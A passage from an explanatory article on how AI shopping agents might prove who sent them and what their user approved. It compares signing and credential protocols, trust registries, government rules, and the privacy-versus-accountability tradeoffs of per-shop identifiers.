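None of these records determines who pays if the agent orders twelve cases of wine instead of twelve bottles. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so existing contracts, card rules and general law determine who bears the loss. The American Arbitration Association has introduced a Legal Context Protocol, which lets an agent find a seller's terms, the governing law and the procedure for disputes. Ana and the shop could use it to find out where to take a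 dispute over the extra wine, but not who should win. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Google and IBM are among the protocol's backers. The association has an interest in the protocol's success because it charges for resolving disputes.

### Protocols that combine the proofs

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and published it in October 2025. The protocol builds on the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth. The shop can tell from the signature that a recognised agent is there to browse or to pay, and the agent can add details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

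x401, from the identity company Proof, lets a website state what it wants to know. According to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*, which follows the company's announcement, a site can ask for proof of age, membership, authority to sign for an organisation or simply that a human is involved. The agent presents a credential and an authorization. The site checks the issuer, the claim and the permitted action. A wine shop could therefore ask for Ana's age and her approval of the order in one exchange.

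KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) gives agents their own identifiers and records each delegation as a credential with a stated scope. Vouched, an identity company, donated it to an industry standards group in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of support. The lowest works with existing logins and JSON Web Tokens, the middle one adds delegation by credential and a way to revoke it, and the highest adds permanent audit records. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods while the seller verified the agent, the buyer and the permission.

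| Scheme | Question it mainly answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator sent the request? | IETF draft, already in use at Cloudflare |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Does Visa recognise this agent as a shopper? | Published by Visa; not a standard from an independent body |
| AP2 | What did the buyer approve? | Published by Google; companies choose whether to support it |
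| x401 | What can the agent prove about the person behind it, and did they approve this action? | Launched by Proof, which plans to submit it to the FIDO Alliance |
| KYA-OS | Which agent is this, and who delegated what to it? | In development, with early demonstrations |
| FIDO's agent work | Is this agent tied to a particular user? | In its early phases, according to NIST |

The wine shop would probably need at least two of these, and Ana's agent would have to support the same ones. If each shop picks its own combination, her agent could be unable to identify itself to some of them.

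### Who decides which issuers count

A fraudster can register `wine-assistant.example`, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. When shops block that address, he can register another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because their method is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. Credentials have the same weakness, since anyone can set up as an issuer and sign a claim that Ana is over 18. The shop must decide whose signatures to trust, or let somebody else decide for it.

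Operators can apply to a large platform such as Cloudflare to have their bots and agents recognised. A small shop couldn't vet thousands of operators itself, but it can rely on Cloudflare's review. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes one distinction that such a review can make. The browser that Cloudflare's customers can control with a program doesn't qualify as a "verified bot", but a URL scanner built on the same browser does, because the scanner's owner directs all its traffic and signs it separately.

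Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but objects that Cloudflare both judges agents and controls their access to sites, an arrangement it says suits Cloudflare's business better than it suits an open web. An operator that failed Cloudflare's review could lose access to many sites at once, and the IETF group's charter directs the group to avoid creating bottlenecks.

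Anyone can publish a list of agents and their keys, and a service can choose which lists to use. Cloudflare has published sample software that reads several lists at once. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard file in which an operator gives an agent's purpose, its keys and how many requests to expect from it. Supporters of lists argue that people can find the keys of a few well-known crawlers by hand, but not those of a million agents.

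Lists avoid a single gatekeeper, but the shop has to judge the people who maintain each list. An operator's own file can contain false claims, as can A2A's Agent Cards. If the shop admits agents from any of five lists, an agent can get in through the one with the weakest checks.

Governments already know who their citizens are, can punish people who lie to them, and can require others to accept their documents. But a shop abroad may not recognise the government that issued a document, and some people have no official papers. A government that issued every agent's identity could also switch off a critic's agent or see where people use theirs, depending on how it built the system.

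**Decentralised schemes.** A decentralised identifier lets its owner publish and replace keys without asking a central authority, sometimes by recording them on a blockchain, a shared record that no single operator controls. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's director argues that centralised identity fails when agents from different organisations deal with each other. Lin and colleagues propose BAID, a scheme in which a person registers on a blockchain and links agents to that registration. They argue that an agent has no legal standing, so a person must be liable for it. The agent also provides a proof that it is running the registered program, which takes milliseconds to check.

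Decentralised identifiers are often easy to create, so a fraudster could make thousands. BAID prevents this by having approved institutions check who each person is, so the shop must still trust those institutions. The blockchain makes the record of who owns which agent harder to alter, but an issuer is still needed. Like other attestation, the proof about the program doesn't cover hostile text that the agent has read.

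For the wine order, the card network may become the most important issuer, because the shop already relies on it to get paid. According to Biometric Update, it is unresolved whether agent identity will become part of the payment system or a separate service. A payment network can vouch for a purchase, but it is poorly suited to an agent that is only booking a free appointment or asking a question.

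### What governments have actually required

The EU has the clearest binding rules, but they cover people rather than agents. Its eIDAS 2.0 regulation requires member states to provide digital identity wallets, which could hold the proof of Ana's age. Otsuka and colleagues note that the regulation was designed for citizens, so it gives her agent no identity. They also list transparency duties under the AI Act that apply from August 2026. These are about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or its output, and don't give a shop a way to find out who sent an agent.

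In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, separately from NIST's project on agents inside companies. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. It places no obligations on private companies, and Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity.

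On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury's financial-crime office and four other American financial regulators said that banks may, but do not have to, accept verifiable credentials when they check a person's identity. Indicio welcomed the statement as help in deciding who can vouch for a buyer.

China has announced a seven-part national standard for connecting AI agents, according to Biometric Update, which cites a report in the *South China Morning Post*. The standard includes a single framework for managing agents' identities. China issues both mandatory and recommended national standards, and it is unclear which kind this is. The report says the standard would allow companies to plug in to standard components, which suggests that it is optional.

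Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents, according to the same article. It already has experience giving residents digital identities that they can use to sign documents. The wine shop can't check an Estonian agent's identity yet.

National schemes could also conflict. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. Similarly, one country might not recognise an identity that another accepts.

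### What services could learn by comparing records

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, services can combine their records about its user, as in Flanagan's example of the job-seeking traveller. An insurer could buy the records of the wine shop and a pharmacy from a data broker, match them by the identifier, and learn about both Ana's wine and her medicine.

Websites already track people in similar ways. Flanagan argues that agents could make this tracking worse because their requests may show what a person wants to achieve, what limits they face and which decisions they are willing to hand over. She gives the example of someone who needs an agent's help with websites because of a disability. Others might use one to look for affordable housing, or to work out whether they can afford to retire. A service can recognise that a visitor is an agent without identifying its user, but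 the information that agents exchange to gain the service's trust might identify the user anyway.

Web Bot Auth deals with part of the problem. Meunier and Major say a signing key must not be tied to a particular person. All of an operator's customers can therefore share `assistant.example`, and the shop can't tell Ana from the rest by the signature alone. This protection is harder to keep if Ana runs an agent on her own website, because the address may identify her. In one of the draft's examples, "Alice's agent" publishes its keys under `agent.alice.example`.

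But a shared address has the same drawback as a shared product name, because the shop can't block another customer's agent without blocking Ana's too. The shop could ask the operator for a separate number for each customer, but if the operator gave every shop the same number for Ana, the tracking problem would return.

Selective disclosure limits what each shop learns about Ana, but shops may still be able to link her visits. In the age check described above, the bank's signature and the list of fingerprints are the same every time, so two shops could match them even if neither learned her name. The bank can avoid this by issuing a batch of credentials that she uses once each. Lin and colleagues describe another approach, using signature schemes that let the holder prove a claim without showing the original signature. The bank can also learn where Ana shops if a shop asks it whether her credential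 has been revoked. A public list of revoked credentials lets the shop check without asking the bank.

The wine shop will still receive a delivery address and perhaps a card number, which link her purchases just as well. These techniques therefore protect her most before she buys anything, for example while her agent compares health insurance or asks a clinic about appointments.

### What privacy costs in accountability

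Ana's phone can give each shop a different identifier that stays the same from one visit to the next. It could use the HMAC function from macaroons with a secret *k*:

*id*₁ = HMAC(*k*, "wine-shop.example")

*id*₂ = HMAC(*k*, "pharmacy.example")

The wine shop can recognise a returning customer or ban a bad one, but it can't match its records with the pharmacy's. One commercial reason to prevent such links, according to Indicio, is that sellers could use a lasting identity to charge each buyer a different price.

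The same separation protects a dishonest buyer. If someone's agent orders from ten shops and the payment fails at each, every shop sees only one failure, so a rule that blocks buyers after three failures never applies. The shops can't warn each other about the buyer, because each knows him by a different name. If he can also replace *k* whenever he likes, he can return under a new name to a shop that has banned him.

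To stop people from escaping a ban by making a new identifier, an issuer can certify only one secret for each person. The phone would then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed the identifier from that secret. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Each person would have only one identifier per shop, but the ten shops still couldn't combine their evidence.

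An issuer that kept a list connecting each person's identifiers could count a fraudster's failures across shops. But the list would also record which shops everyone's agents had visited, and a thief, an employee or a government might want it. Encrypting each entry so that only the issuer and a court together could open it would make casual misuse harder. It would also make tracing slower, and a shop that had lost €120 might decide not to bother.
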